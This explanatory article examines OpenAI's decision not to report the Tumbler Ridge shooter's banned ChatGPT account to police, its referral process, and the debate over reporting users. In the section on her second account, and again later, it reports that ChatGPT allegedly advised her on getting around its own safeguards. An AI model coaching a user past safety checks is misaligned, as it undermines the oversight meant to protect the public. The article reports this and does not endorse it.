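# OpenAI's debate and policy changes on reporting threatening ChatGPT users to police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

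## The Tumbler Ridge attack and the account OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scans its users' conversations for signs of violence. It bans some of the users it finds this way and also reports a smaller number to the police. In June 2025 it banned a user who had been describing gun violence. It considered reporting her to the Canadian police but decided not to. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in and around a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The killings turned a company procedure into a public issue, raising questions about when OpenAI reports ChatGPT users to the police, who decides, and what changed after the attack.

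OpenAI calls a report it makes to police on its own initiative a referral. In an emergency request, by contrast, police ask the company for a user's data because someone's life is at risk. After the attack, Global News noted in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to police. In practice, OpenAI both set the test for a referral and applied it.

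### The attack

Tumbler Ridge is a town of about 2,700 people in the Rockies of British Columbia, near the Alberta border. At about 1:20 p.m. on 10 February, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices the town, received a report of an active shooter at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, according to B.C. RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026). Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who had dropped out of the school four years before, had already shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. At the school she killed five pupils and a teaching assistant, and then herself.

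Press reports differ on the number of dead, mostly because they count different people. The official list, in B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), has eight names: the shooter's mother and half-brother at the house, and five children aged 12 and 13 and a 39-year-old woman at the school. Reports of nine dead include the shooter, and reports of six dead children add the half-brother to the five pupils. A first-day figure of ten was wrong, and police corrected it to nine, including the shooter, according to CFTK-TV's *What we know about the victims of the mass shooting*. DW reported that one victim whom officers had believed dead was alive with serious injuries. The number of injured is less certain. Reports in February gave at least 25, and The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*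 (2026) gave 27 ten months later.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on 28 April 2026, describes how a conversation can lead to a referral. The post came ten months after the decision on Van Rootselaar's account, so some details may not have applied in June 2025, but the company's statements about her case match the process it outlines.

OpenAI first screens users' writing and behavior with several automated systems: classifiers, which sort text into categories; reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering; hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material; and blocklists. When one of these systems finds something of concern, it flags the conversation or account, and a person then reviews it.

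A trained reviewer can read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. OpenAI limits this access, keeps it within secure systems and requires reviewers to keep what they see confidential. It uses people at this stage because software may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the intent behind it. ChatGPT users write about violence in fiction and history essays, or because they are angry or afraid, and a classifier can easily mistake this for a threat. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find that the user broke OpenAI's usage policies, or escalate the case for closer examination.

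When a breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and takes steps to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases go no further and involve only the company and the user.

A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation because reviewers see signs of possible serious harm in the real world. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team does this work. At this stage staff assess the overall level of risk against structured criteria, with "additional context and expertise". OpenAI does not specify in the post what the additional context is, so it is hard to tell how much more an investigator sees than the first reviewer did. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with the difficult cases.

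The last step is referral to the police, which OpenAI makes when conversations point to what it calls an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, has said that the investigations team and the legal department, which both report to him, define and apply the standards for this step.

A ban and a referral to police therefore depend on different judgements. Reviewers can decide on a ban by checking what a user wrote against the rules, but to decide on a referral they have to predict what the person will do offline, and they may have little besides the same text as evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI judged that Van Rootselaar had clearly broken the rules but did not appear to be an imminent danger to anyone.

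### The June 2025 decision

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the ban public on 20 February 2026, ten days after the attack. Some of its information came from an OpenAI spokeswoman and some from unnamed "people familiar with the matter". OpenAI disclosed more six days later in a letter from O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

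The unnamed sources told the Journal that Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI has confirmed that its automated system detected the account, and gave the ground as "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. One of the lawsuits over the shooting gives the flag a stronger label, "gun violence activity and planning", as Bond (2026) reported for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The word "planning" matters because OpenAI said it didn't call the police because it had found no planning of the kind that would justify a call. Even if the lawsuit has the label right, an automated label only prompts human review, which did take place in this case.

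O'Leary wrote that they had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policies, and it shut the account down that month.

The referral caused an argument. According to the Journal, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some of them read the chats as an indication of potential real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered telling the RCMP and did not do so, but the alarm among the staff and the appeal to the leaders rest on the newspaper's unnamed sources. (Lawsuits filed in September 2026 go further and claim that executives overruled the safety team, which OpenAI denies.)

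The spokeswoman told the Journal that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met the criteria for a report, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary worded it slightly differently, writing that "based on what we could see at that time," the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

A person can be dangerous without ever typing out a plan, and a reviewer who waits for a plan will miss that person. OpenAI has more or less conceded this, since it loosened its criteria on this point and said it would refer the account under the newer version. The company first said it had found no "credible or imminent planning", but in the letter it changed "or" to "and". Read strictly, the later wording leaves room for planning that looked credible but not imminent, though the change may just be loose drafting.

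The most detailed public account of the chats is second-hand, which makes the decision harder to judge. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI had closed one of Van Rootselaar's accounts after she asked ChatGPT about scenarios for a mass killing at a well-known, real shopping mall. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's requests for comment.

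If the report is accurate, the chats the reviewers saw mentioned a real place, a mall, which makes them harder to dismiss as fantasy. They still did not amount to a plan for the actual attack, in which Van Rootselaar targeted her own family and her former school. A reviewer could also have taken the mall for the setting of a story or a game. Van Rootselaar did build a game that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall on Roblox, a platform where users make and share games. Roblox said two days after the attack that it had removed her account, CKOM reported.

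OpenAI's reviewers probably knew nothing about the Roblox game. According to the company, they look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour. The public learned of the game, and of pictures Van Rootselaar had posted of herself at a shooting range, only after the killings. There is also no sign that the reviewers had the local police file. The Journal reported that officers had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

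OpenAI had the chats and the RCMP had the history, but neither had both. This is a strong point in favour of the employees who wanted to call the police, because a report that seemed weak to OpenAI might have seemed much more serious to an officer who remembered taking guns out of that house.

It is unclear whether a call to police would have saved anyone. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said on 23 February that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings, and three days later he said outright that they could have been prevented. But police had never seized the shotgun they believe she used at the house, according to B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also never seized the main gun used at the school, and three days after the attack they did not know where it had come from. Without knowing when she got that gun, nobody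 can tell whether officers visiting the house in June 2025 would have found it.

### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI found it only after the RCMP had made her name public, and then passed it to the police. The company already had a system for catching people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activity. O'Leary acknowledged in her letter that the system had missed the second account, but she did not explain how or say when the account was opened.

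The failure matters to the June decision as well as to the months after it. When OpenAI bans a dangerous user and tells nobody, the ban is the only protection it provides, and it works only if the user cannot come back. Reviewers are also supposed to weigh a user's behaviour over time, but they can't do that unless they know that two accounts belong to the same person. If a reviewer had opened a flagged chat on the second account, it would presumably have looked like a first offence.

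Mother Jones reported that, while she was using this account, ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards. If so, the conversations that followed may have been harder for the automated systems to catch than the ones in June. OpenAI has said it did not know of the account until after the shooting.

### What OpenAI told officials in February 2026

By coincidence, OpenAI met the British Columbia government on the day of the attack and the day after to discuss regulation and a possible office in the province. CJME reported the timeline, which Eby gave to reporters. The company met Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for artificial intelligence, at around 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, about ten minutes after police received the first report of a shooter. On 11 February it met Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, a couple of hours after police had named Van Rootselaar. On 12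 February OpenAI asked Sali how to reach the RCMP.

Eby said the company did not mention having any information of concern at either meeting. Its silence on 10 February means little, because the attack had barely begun and the shooter had not been publicly named. Its silence on 11 February is more awkward, because OpenAI had banned the account eight months earlier and the name was now public. But the name had been out for only a couple of hours, which left little time to match it to an old case and alert staff who had come to talk about office space. Eby's timeline does not establish whether they knew. According to the province, they also did not raise the matter when they asked for a contact the next day. The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes only a request for contact information.

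OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting it "proactively reached out" to the RCMP with information on Van Rootselaar and her use of ChatGPT. The RCMP have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. Neither statement gives an exact date, and the request of 12 February is the best clue. An RCMP spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, also called the Journal's headline about employees who "raised alarms" somewhat misleading, because the employees had raised them only within the company.

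### The unpublished chats

Police have had the transcripts since February, according to remarks by Eby that CP24 (2026) reported. The full chats were still unpublished on 6 December 2026, so anyone outside the investigation and the lawsuits had to rely on OpenAI's brief descriptions, the Journal's sources and the excerpts in Mother Jones. OpenAI has resisted more than one demand for disclosure. In October it went to the Supreme Court of British Columbia to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents related to the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

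Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, where the company asked a federal court to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" when so much of the material had already reached the press, and ordered the logs released on 8 December with narrow redactions. That release will exclude the conversations about weapons and explosives while the two sides work out a proposal for filing them under seal.

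## The summer 2025 meeting on when to call the police

In the summer of 2025, months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI employees met to work out when the company should report a user to the police. Outsiders first learned of the meeting from a Wall Street Journal report by Georgia Wells, which AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates to 2 May 2026, nearly three months after the killings. The case for caution probably seemed stronger to the employees at the meeting than to her readers, who knew about the attack.

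According to the Journal, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal took part. They were to review about ten cases and use them to set referral criteria, the written tests a case must meet before OpenAI contacts the police. Starting from cases makes sense because two careful readers can agree on a standard like "imminent and credible risk" and still disagree about whether an angry teenager's chat meets it. American law also gave them no clear duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki.

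This meeting was about a general rule and was separate from the argument over Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, which took place around the same time, in June 2025. It is unclear whether Van Rootselaar's case was among the ten, or what the meeting decided, if anything.

### Fifteen to thirty referrals a year

The investigators wanted OpenAI to call the police more often. At the time it typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short digest of the Journal's report. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI had not already referred any of the ten cases discussed at the meeting, referring them all would have added between a third and two-thirds to a normal year's total.

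"Typically" should not carry much weight here, because ChatGPT came out in late November 2022 and OpenAI had only two full calendar years to generalise from by the summer of 2025. OpenAI's published report on government requests for user data doesn't show how often the company contacted police, because it counts requests from the authorities rather than referrals to them. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It counted over 200 referrals of its own in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so the earlier practice did not last.

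A strict standard would explain a low number, but so could inexperience. The investigations team had been set up to look for problems other than threats of violence. In early 2025 it was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). By June the automated systems were flagging threats, since that is how OpenAI found Van Rootselaar, but staff may have had little experience of deciding what to do next.

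Staffing may have mattered too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Such a team will miss some dangerous users whatever the criteria are, and looser criteria would give it more cases to investigate.

OpenAI's reluctance to call the authorities extended beyond threats of shootings. The Journal later found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some of those users were presumably students or novelists, or just curious. But the lack of a single report in hundreds of cases suggests that OpenAI normally banned such users and rarely called the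 authorities.

Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, has publicly expressed a similar view. He said that police, not company employees, should judge which threats are real, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). This goes further than asking for a few more referrals a year, because OpenAI would have to send police the cases it is unsure about, most of which would turn out to be harmless. Marple does not say in these remarks that he attended the summer meeting, so they show only that one former team member holds this view.

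### The legal team's objections

The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. It also warned against over-enforcement, meaning action against people who pose no real danger, and said that a police visit can distress a young person and their family.

A case at another company gave that worry some basis. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described a teenage girl who had joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection software picked up the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her on school grounds within hours. This account comes from the girl's lawyer. OpenAI's lawyers feared the same outcome, in which a child is arrested before anyone has worked out whether she meant what she said.

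In the same article, Jeff Patterson, the chief executive of Gaggle, whose monitoring software schools use on their pupils, said of a different case that he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment." A school can do that because it knows the pupil and can speak to her or her parents. It is much harder for OpenAI to find a response between doing nothing and calling the police, because it knows the user only through an account.

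In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly argued for more privacy for ChatGPT users. He told the podcaster Theo Von that they should have "the same concept of privacy for your conversations with AI" as they have with a therapist. Dazed reported him saying that people, especially young people, were using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach and telling it the most personal things in their lives. The law protects what patients tell doctors and clients tell lawyers, but Altman said nobody had worked out an equivalent for ChatGPT.

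Altman was talking about confidentiality in general, so the remark is weak evidence of his position on referrals. Therapists' confidentiality also has limits. In much of the United States, a therapist may, or must, warn others when a patient threatens to kill someone. Inshorts attributes the privacy argument at the meeting to the legal team and does not mention Altman. His interviews show that he leaned toward privacy, but not that he attended the meeting.

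OpenAI's privacy plans include a similar exception. In a statement opposing a demand from The New York Times for users' chats, OpenAI said it wanted to encrypt conversations so that nobody else, not "even OpenAI", could read them. Automated systems would still look for danger, and a small team of human reviewers might see the most serious cases, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. The ten cases must have raised the harder question of what to do when a reviewer has read the chat and still can't tell whether the user means it.

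### The student in Tennessee and the teenager in Texas

Wells's report also contrasts a high-school student in Tennessee, whom OpenAI reported to the police, with a teenager in Texas who had been role-playing school shootings with ChatGPT and was not reported.

Role-play is among the hardest material for a reviewer to judge. The user may describe weapons and victims in great detail because the story calls for it, and never state an intention of their own. Someone rehearsing an attack could write the same text. This may be why OpenAI didn't report the Texas case, though that is a guess.

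It is unclear what happened to either teenager afterwards, which is the most important part of the comparison. The Tennessee referral may have saved lives if the student had a gun and a plan, but if the student was joking, it may have led to the kind of visit OpenAI's lawyers were worried about. Nobody can judge the Texas decision either without knowing what that teenager did next.

A mistaken referral could do a lot of damage in Tennessee. ProPublica followed a different pupil there, a straight-A student with no disciplinary record, whom it calls D.C. A parent had seen a video and reported it to the school, which brought in the local police. D.C. went to the administrators the next day to explain and apologise, and according to his father they said they understood it was a dumb mistake. In a press release, the school described it as a prank threat meant as a joke between friends. It expelled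 him for a year anyway, and he was charged with a felony for threatening mass violence. OpenAI had nothing to do with this case, but a company that reports a Tennessee teenager to the police has no control over what the school and the prosecutors do afterwards, even if everyone later agrees that the threat was a joke.

### OpenAI's position and the sources for the account

The Inshorts digest includes no reply from OpenAI. The company had posted its public position on 28 April, four days before the date of the Journal's report. There it described its referral criteria as "flexible" enough to cover users who never spell out a plan. The post describes the rules as of April 2026, so it doesn't show whether the legal team resisted more referrals the summer before.

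The account of the meeting therefore rests on the Journal's reporting. Inshorts names none of the employees involved and identifies the two sides only as "staff" and "legal team". After Tumbler Ridge, an employee who wanted more referrals would have had more reason to talk to a reporter than a company lawyer would, which could have biased the account. The Inshorts headline also overstates the facts by calling the people OpenAI did not report "violent users", when they are known only to have written about violence.

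The lawsuits filed in September 2026 instead allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators on Van Rootselaar, Bond reported. Jason Kwon, who oversees both the investigators and the lawyers, denies that politics or public relations play any part in these decisions. The Journal's report on the summer meeting does not support the lawsuits' claim about public relations, since global affairs is not among the four groups it placed there. The Journal's account and the lawsuits' could still both be true, because the first concerns a general rule and the second a single case.

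## The arguments for and against reporting more users

OpenAI's investigators wanted to report more users, while its lawyers urged caution. Outside experts have split along similar lines since the shooting. Hardly anyone objects to calling the police about a user who names a victim, a weapon and a date. The disagreement is over the many users whose messages are less specific.

### An example with invented numbers

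Every number in this example is invented. Suppose ChatGPT has 1 billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A very good automated detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 99 planners and about 1 million harmless people, so at this stage about one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous.

Human reviewers then read the chats. They dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones, which leaves about 89 planners and 10,000 harmless users. If OpenAI refers them all to the police, more than 99% of its referrals will be false positives, or harmless people judged dangerous. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Planners are so rare that, even with careful review, a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false positives than there are planners.

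OpenAI can move the reviewers' threshold, but both figures move with it. The table adds a stricter and a looser version, also invented.

| Threshold | False flags dismissed | True flags kept | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Harmless users per planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.9% | 60% | 59 | 1,000 | 17 |
| Middle | 99% | 90% | 89 | 10,000 | 112 |
| Loose | 95% | 97% | 96 | 50,000 | 521 |

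Going from strict to middle finds 30 more planners, but also reports about 300 harmless people for each one. Going from middle to loose finds only seven more, and reports nearly 6,000 harmless people for each. Someone who wants more reporting can answer that any one of those seven might kill eight people, and that this risk justifies 6,000 short conversations with a police officer. Someone who wants less will say that the conversations are not always short. Most of the dispute is about what a mistaken referral does to the person reported, which can't be calculated from these numbers.

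The example also has several limits. The true error rates are unknown because AI companies largely don't publish them, according to research cited in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026). In mid-2025, OpenAI was making 15 to 30 referrals a year, far fewer than the example's 10,000, so its reviewers either were much better than the invented ones at recognizing harmless users or were also dismissing many dangerous ones. The example divides people into planners and harmless users, but some of the "harmless" may be suicidal, or violent at home, and might benefit from a visit. It also treats a referral as the end of the process, although police can investigate before visiting anyone.

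### How often attackers reveal their plans

The case for more reporting draws on research into what threat-assessment specialists call leakage. *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), from the American research organisation CNA, defines leakage as a would-be attacker communicating, intentionally or not, an intent to do harm. CNA describes a man who wanted to "set the record for the most kills" and belonged to an online chat group that glorified school shootings. He told a fellow hospital patient about a document he had written. The patient told the police, and the attack never happened.

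Leakage, or telling someone of an intent to do harm, is common among people who go on to kill. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 of them (46.5%) had leaked. Young attackers leaked far more often. Eighteen of the 21 aged 20 or under had done so, as had 12 of the 13 who attacked schools below college level. Van Rootselaar would fall into both groups.

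A newer study, *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026), found a much higher overall rate of leakage, 85.7% among 175 American attackers from 1999 to 2024. But the researchers counted violent thoughts as well as intentions, and they describe their sample as attackers with identifiable warning behaviours, so 85.7% is probably too high for attackers in general.

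OpenAI's reviewers see a warning and have to guess whether an attack will follow. Neither figure measures how often one does, because the researchers started with attackers and looked back for warnings. Even if every attacker leaked, nearly everyone who wrote something alarming could still be harmless, as in the example above.

It is also unclear how well the research applies to chatbots. Peterson and her colleagues counted only communication to a third party. Of the 79 who leaked, 52 did so in person and 10 online, and the data end three years before ChatGPT came out. A person typing to ChatGPT may believe that nobody will read it, which makes the chat more like a diary than a threat. People can be unusually honest in a diary, but they can also make things up.

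Still, the research is evidence against OpenAI's insistence in June 2025 on imminent planning. The attackers that Schildkraut and colleagues studied spent about ten months planning on average, though some took a day and others several years. For most of that time, an attack is not imminent. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the killings in Tumbler Ridge. Peterson and colleagues also found that 44 of the 79 who leaked had threatened violence only in general terms, and they warned that threat assessors who concentrate on specific threats may miss chances to intervene. But harmless people write vague threats too, so a company that stops requiring a target and a date moves toward the bottom row of the table.

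Another argument for having companies report users is that family and friends may not. Katherine Schweit, a retired FBI agent who studied 160 active-shooter incidents for the bureau, told ABC News that the people closest to an attacker are often the least likely to go to the police, according to Good Morning America's *Phenomenon of 'leakage' key to heading off mass shootings*. A mother, for example, may not want to believe her son would attack anyone. OpenAI's reviewers have no such loyalty, but they also know much less about the user than his mother does.

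### What police can find out

Police can learn more about a user than OpenAI can from text alone. They can look up whether the person owns guns and whether officers have been to the house before, and they can talk to the family. In Van Rootselaar's case, the RCMP already had a file.

Police could use records of this kind to decide whom to look into first. In Schildkraut and colleagues' sample, 64% of attackers had dealt with the police before. The middle row of the table has 89 planners and 10,000 harmless users. If 64% of those planners but only 10% of the harmless users have a police record of some sort (the 10% is invented), a quick search would pick out about 57 planners and 1,000 others. About one person in 19 on that shorter list would be dangerous, compared with one in 113 before. Police could draw up the list without visiting anyone, while OpenAI could not draw it up itself. But police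 shouldn't stop there, because the other 32 planners would have no record.

This is the best argument for referring doubtful cases, but it depends on police having the time and skill to use them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into ChatGPT, including messages from users with mental-health problems. Some older evidence supports this. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a survey of officers in Michigan and North Carolina from 1998 and 1999. About 45% of stations had received at least one warning from a mental-health professional about a violent patient, but only 24% of the officers said their station had a policy on when and how to warn potential victims.

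A large volume of reports is also a problem, because police could miss a warning about a real attacker. American platforms must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which forwards it to police, and researchers cited by Cheon and colleagues have documented poor-quality reports and overloaded officers. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, proposes that companies send serious threats to a tipline, where specialists would decide which ones the police should see. That would spare officers most of the false positives, but without access to police records, the specialists would be guessing from the same text as OpenAI.

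### Harm from police visits

There is little direct evidence on what happens when police visit someone because of a chat with an AI. Van Dort, who favours mandatory reporting, concedes that these visits can startle people and escalate into serious harm. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 warning that software similar to OpenAI's system, which looks for signs of suicide risk on social media, can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary detention in hospital.

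The danger is greatest when the person is in a mental-health crisis. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a 35-year-old man in Florida with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became convinced that a ChatGPT persona called Juliette was conscious and that OpenAI had killed her. He turned violent towards his father, and police shot him dead when he charged at them with a butcher's knife. The paper's account doesn't mention a referral, and by that point somebody had to intervene. But a violence detector would flag the chats of a user like him, and an earlier referral might have led officers to get him to a hospital, or it might have brought about the same confrontation sooner.

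A referral to police can lead to a criminal case even if no violence occurs. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic alerted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats, according to Cheon and colleagues. She may have meant it, but they point out that some laws against threats assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it. Courts would have to decide whether words typed only to a chatbot count.

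New York is an example of how many people can be reported when the threshold is low. Its SAFE Act of 2013 requires mental-health providers to report patients who are "likely" to do harm, and about 75,000 people ended up in a database as a result, according to the medical news site MDedge. Andrew Cuomo, the governor at the time, said that this had kept guns away from dangerously mentally ill people. It may have, but probably far fewer than 75,000 of them would have attacked someone.

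People who want more reporting can fairly reply that bad policing causes these harms, and that an officer can make a phone call or bring a nurse instead of arriving armed. But OpenAI sends the same report to a force with a trained crisis team and to one without, so the harm from a mistaken report depends partly on where the user lives.

### People who stop confiding in ChatGPT

Reporting can also do harm without any police visits if users learn of it and stop talking to chatbots about their distress. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) makes this argument in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, published in the Tyee, a Canadian news site. He teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia and has studied how AI systems should respond to vulnerable people. He writes that these people confide in chatbots because the exchange feels private and free of judgement.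 If they think the wrong sentence will bring the police, the most vulnerable may stop confiding in them. He adds that nobody has studied this effect or raised it in the public negotiations after the shooting.

Nobody has measured how much the fear of being reported keeps users from confiding in ChatGPT, so the effect could be large or close to nothing. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, in a 2019 study cited by Cheon and colleagues in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercion. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a frightened user may not know that, and many people think about hurting both themselves and others. Peterson and colleagues found that attackers who had been suicidal beforehand had 3.7 times the odds of leaking their plans to others, and those with a history of counselling had seven times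 the odds. They interpreted leaks mainly as cries for help and warned that a bad response would discourage others from speaking up.

This matters to public safety as well as to the users. Suppose the loose threshold in the table becomes widely known and one planner in ten stops writing about it to ChatGPT. OpenAI would then refer 86 planners instead of 96, fewer than the 89 it would have found at the middle threshold. It would also still be reporting tens of thousands of harmless people to police. The one-in-ten figure is also invented, but it shows how small a chilling effect could cancel out the gain from the looser threshold.

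There are two decent replies. First, ChatGPT users already know, or could know, that OpenAI scans their chats, and enormous numbers of them still use it. Second, someone set on killing people isn't necessarily careful. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after her ban, though she reportedly got advice there on evading its safeguards.

### Private chats and Geist's case for transparency

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, written within weeks of the attack, Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, argues that a duty to report what users type in private would encourage companies to watch them more closely. He also argues that the duty would be hard to confine to chatbots. Text messages, emails and documents stored online all pass through technology companies, so the same rule could eventually cover almost everything people write. "We'd be reluctant to say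 that we want Google to actively monitor emails," he told BetaKit, and he saw no significant difference between monitoring emails and monitoring chatbot conversations.

The comparison with email is imperfect because an email goes to a person who can raise the alarm, while a chat with ChatGPT has no other human reader. ChatGPT also answers, and a company might reasonably have more responsibility for a conversation when its own product takes part. The more obvious reply to Geist is that OpenAI monitors its users anyway, so Van Rootselaar had little privacy left by the time its staff argued over calling the police.

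Cheon and colleagues would not accept that last point. They use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information moves in keeping with the setting where someone first shared it, and each new recipient or purpose needs its own justification. On this view, the company's earlier review of a chat does not justify giving it to the police. A reviewer enforcing the company's rules can close an account, but once the police have the chat, a prosecutor can use it as evidence.

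Geist is open to OpenAI reporting some users to the police. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have done more good than a ban, but he wants people to judge the company on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He told BetaKit that the process, from what he had heard of it, "sounds quite reasonable." It bothered him that a federal minister had to summon executives to Ottawa to find out what the rules were. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

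In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from six American AI companies, and three of the researchers independently graded what each company disclosed. OpenAI did better than the others on several points. It was the only company that limited referrals to imminent risks to people's lives or safety, and the only one that said humans make the decision. But none of the six said which facts decide a case or whether it tells users afterwards that it has reported them.

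Yearly totals would help less than Geist suggests. In the middle row of the table, a company that published its total would report 10,089 referrals, but readers could not tell that 89 of them were right unless the police disclosed what they found. Publishing the standards could also help a careful attacker word messages to avoid being reported. Cheon and colleagues try to prevent this by asking companies to disclose the factors that count, such as weapons and preparation, while keeping the detection software secret.

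Bélisle-Pipon shares Geist's dislike of secret company rules but wants more than disclosure. He calls OpenAI's promises to report more users a "surveillance substitution" because Canada lacked rules for AI systems and the company filled the gap by policing the people who use them. He wants Parliament to define when a company must refer someone, and independent professionals to distinguish users who are thinking about violence from those who intend it. This would probably still mean more police reports than Geist would like, but it would let voters change the threshold, which they can't do while OpenAI sets it. Bélisle-Pipon also wants regulators to look at how ChatGPT responds when a user keeps returning to violence, a question that changing the number of referrals wouldn't answer.

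### What the law allowed

Since neither American nor Canadian law obliged OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, what matters is when each would have allowed it.

The main US law is the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars communications companies from handing customers' messages to the government. Under section 2702, a provider may do so if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. It may also give police material that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. OpenAI would probably struggle to use that second exception, because it deliberately runs software to look for violent chats.

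OpenAI's policy on disclosing user data, in force from January 2026, used almost the same words as the emergency exception. Van Dort points out that Congress has imposed a duty to report elsewhere. Companies must report any child exploitation material they find, though they don't have to look for it, and the largest can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. The European Union goes further and requires online platforms to alert the authorities promptly when they find signs of a serious threat to someone's life or safety.

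It is not certain that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel thought it probably does, but said its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise, according to Perkins Coie's summary, *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects lawsuits to settle what responsibility AI companies have to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

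The Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) allows a private company to give personal information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, ongoing or imminent crime. The company may also disclose information to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If it uses the emergency rule, it must tell the person the information is about in writing, without delay, so OpenAI would have to tell a suspected gunman that it had contacted the police.

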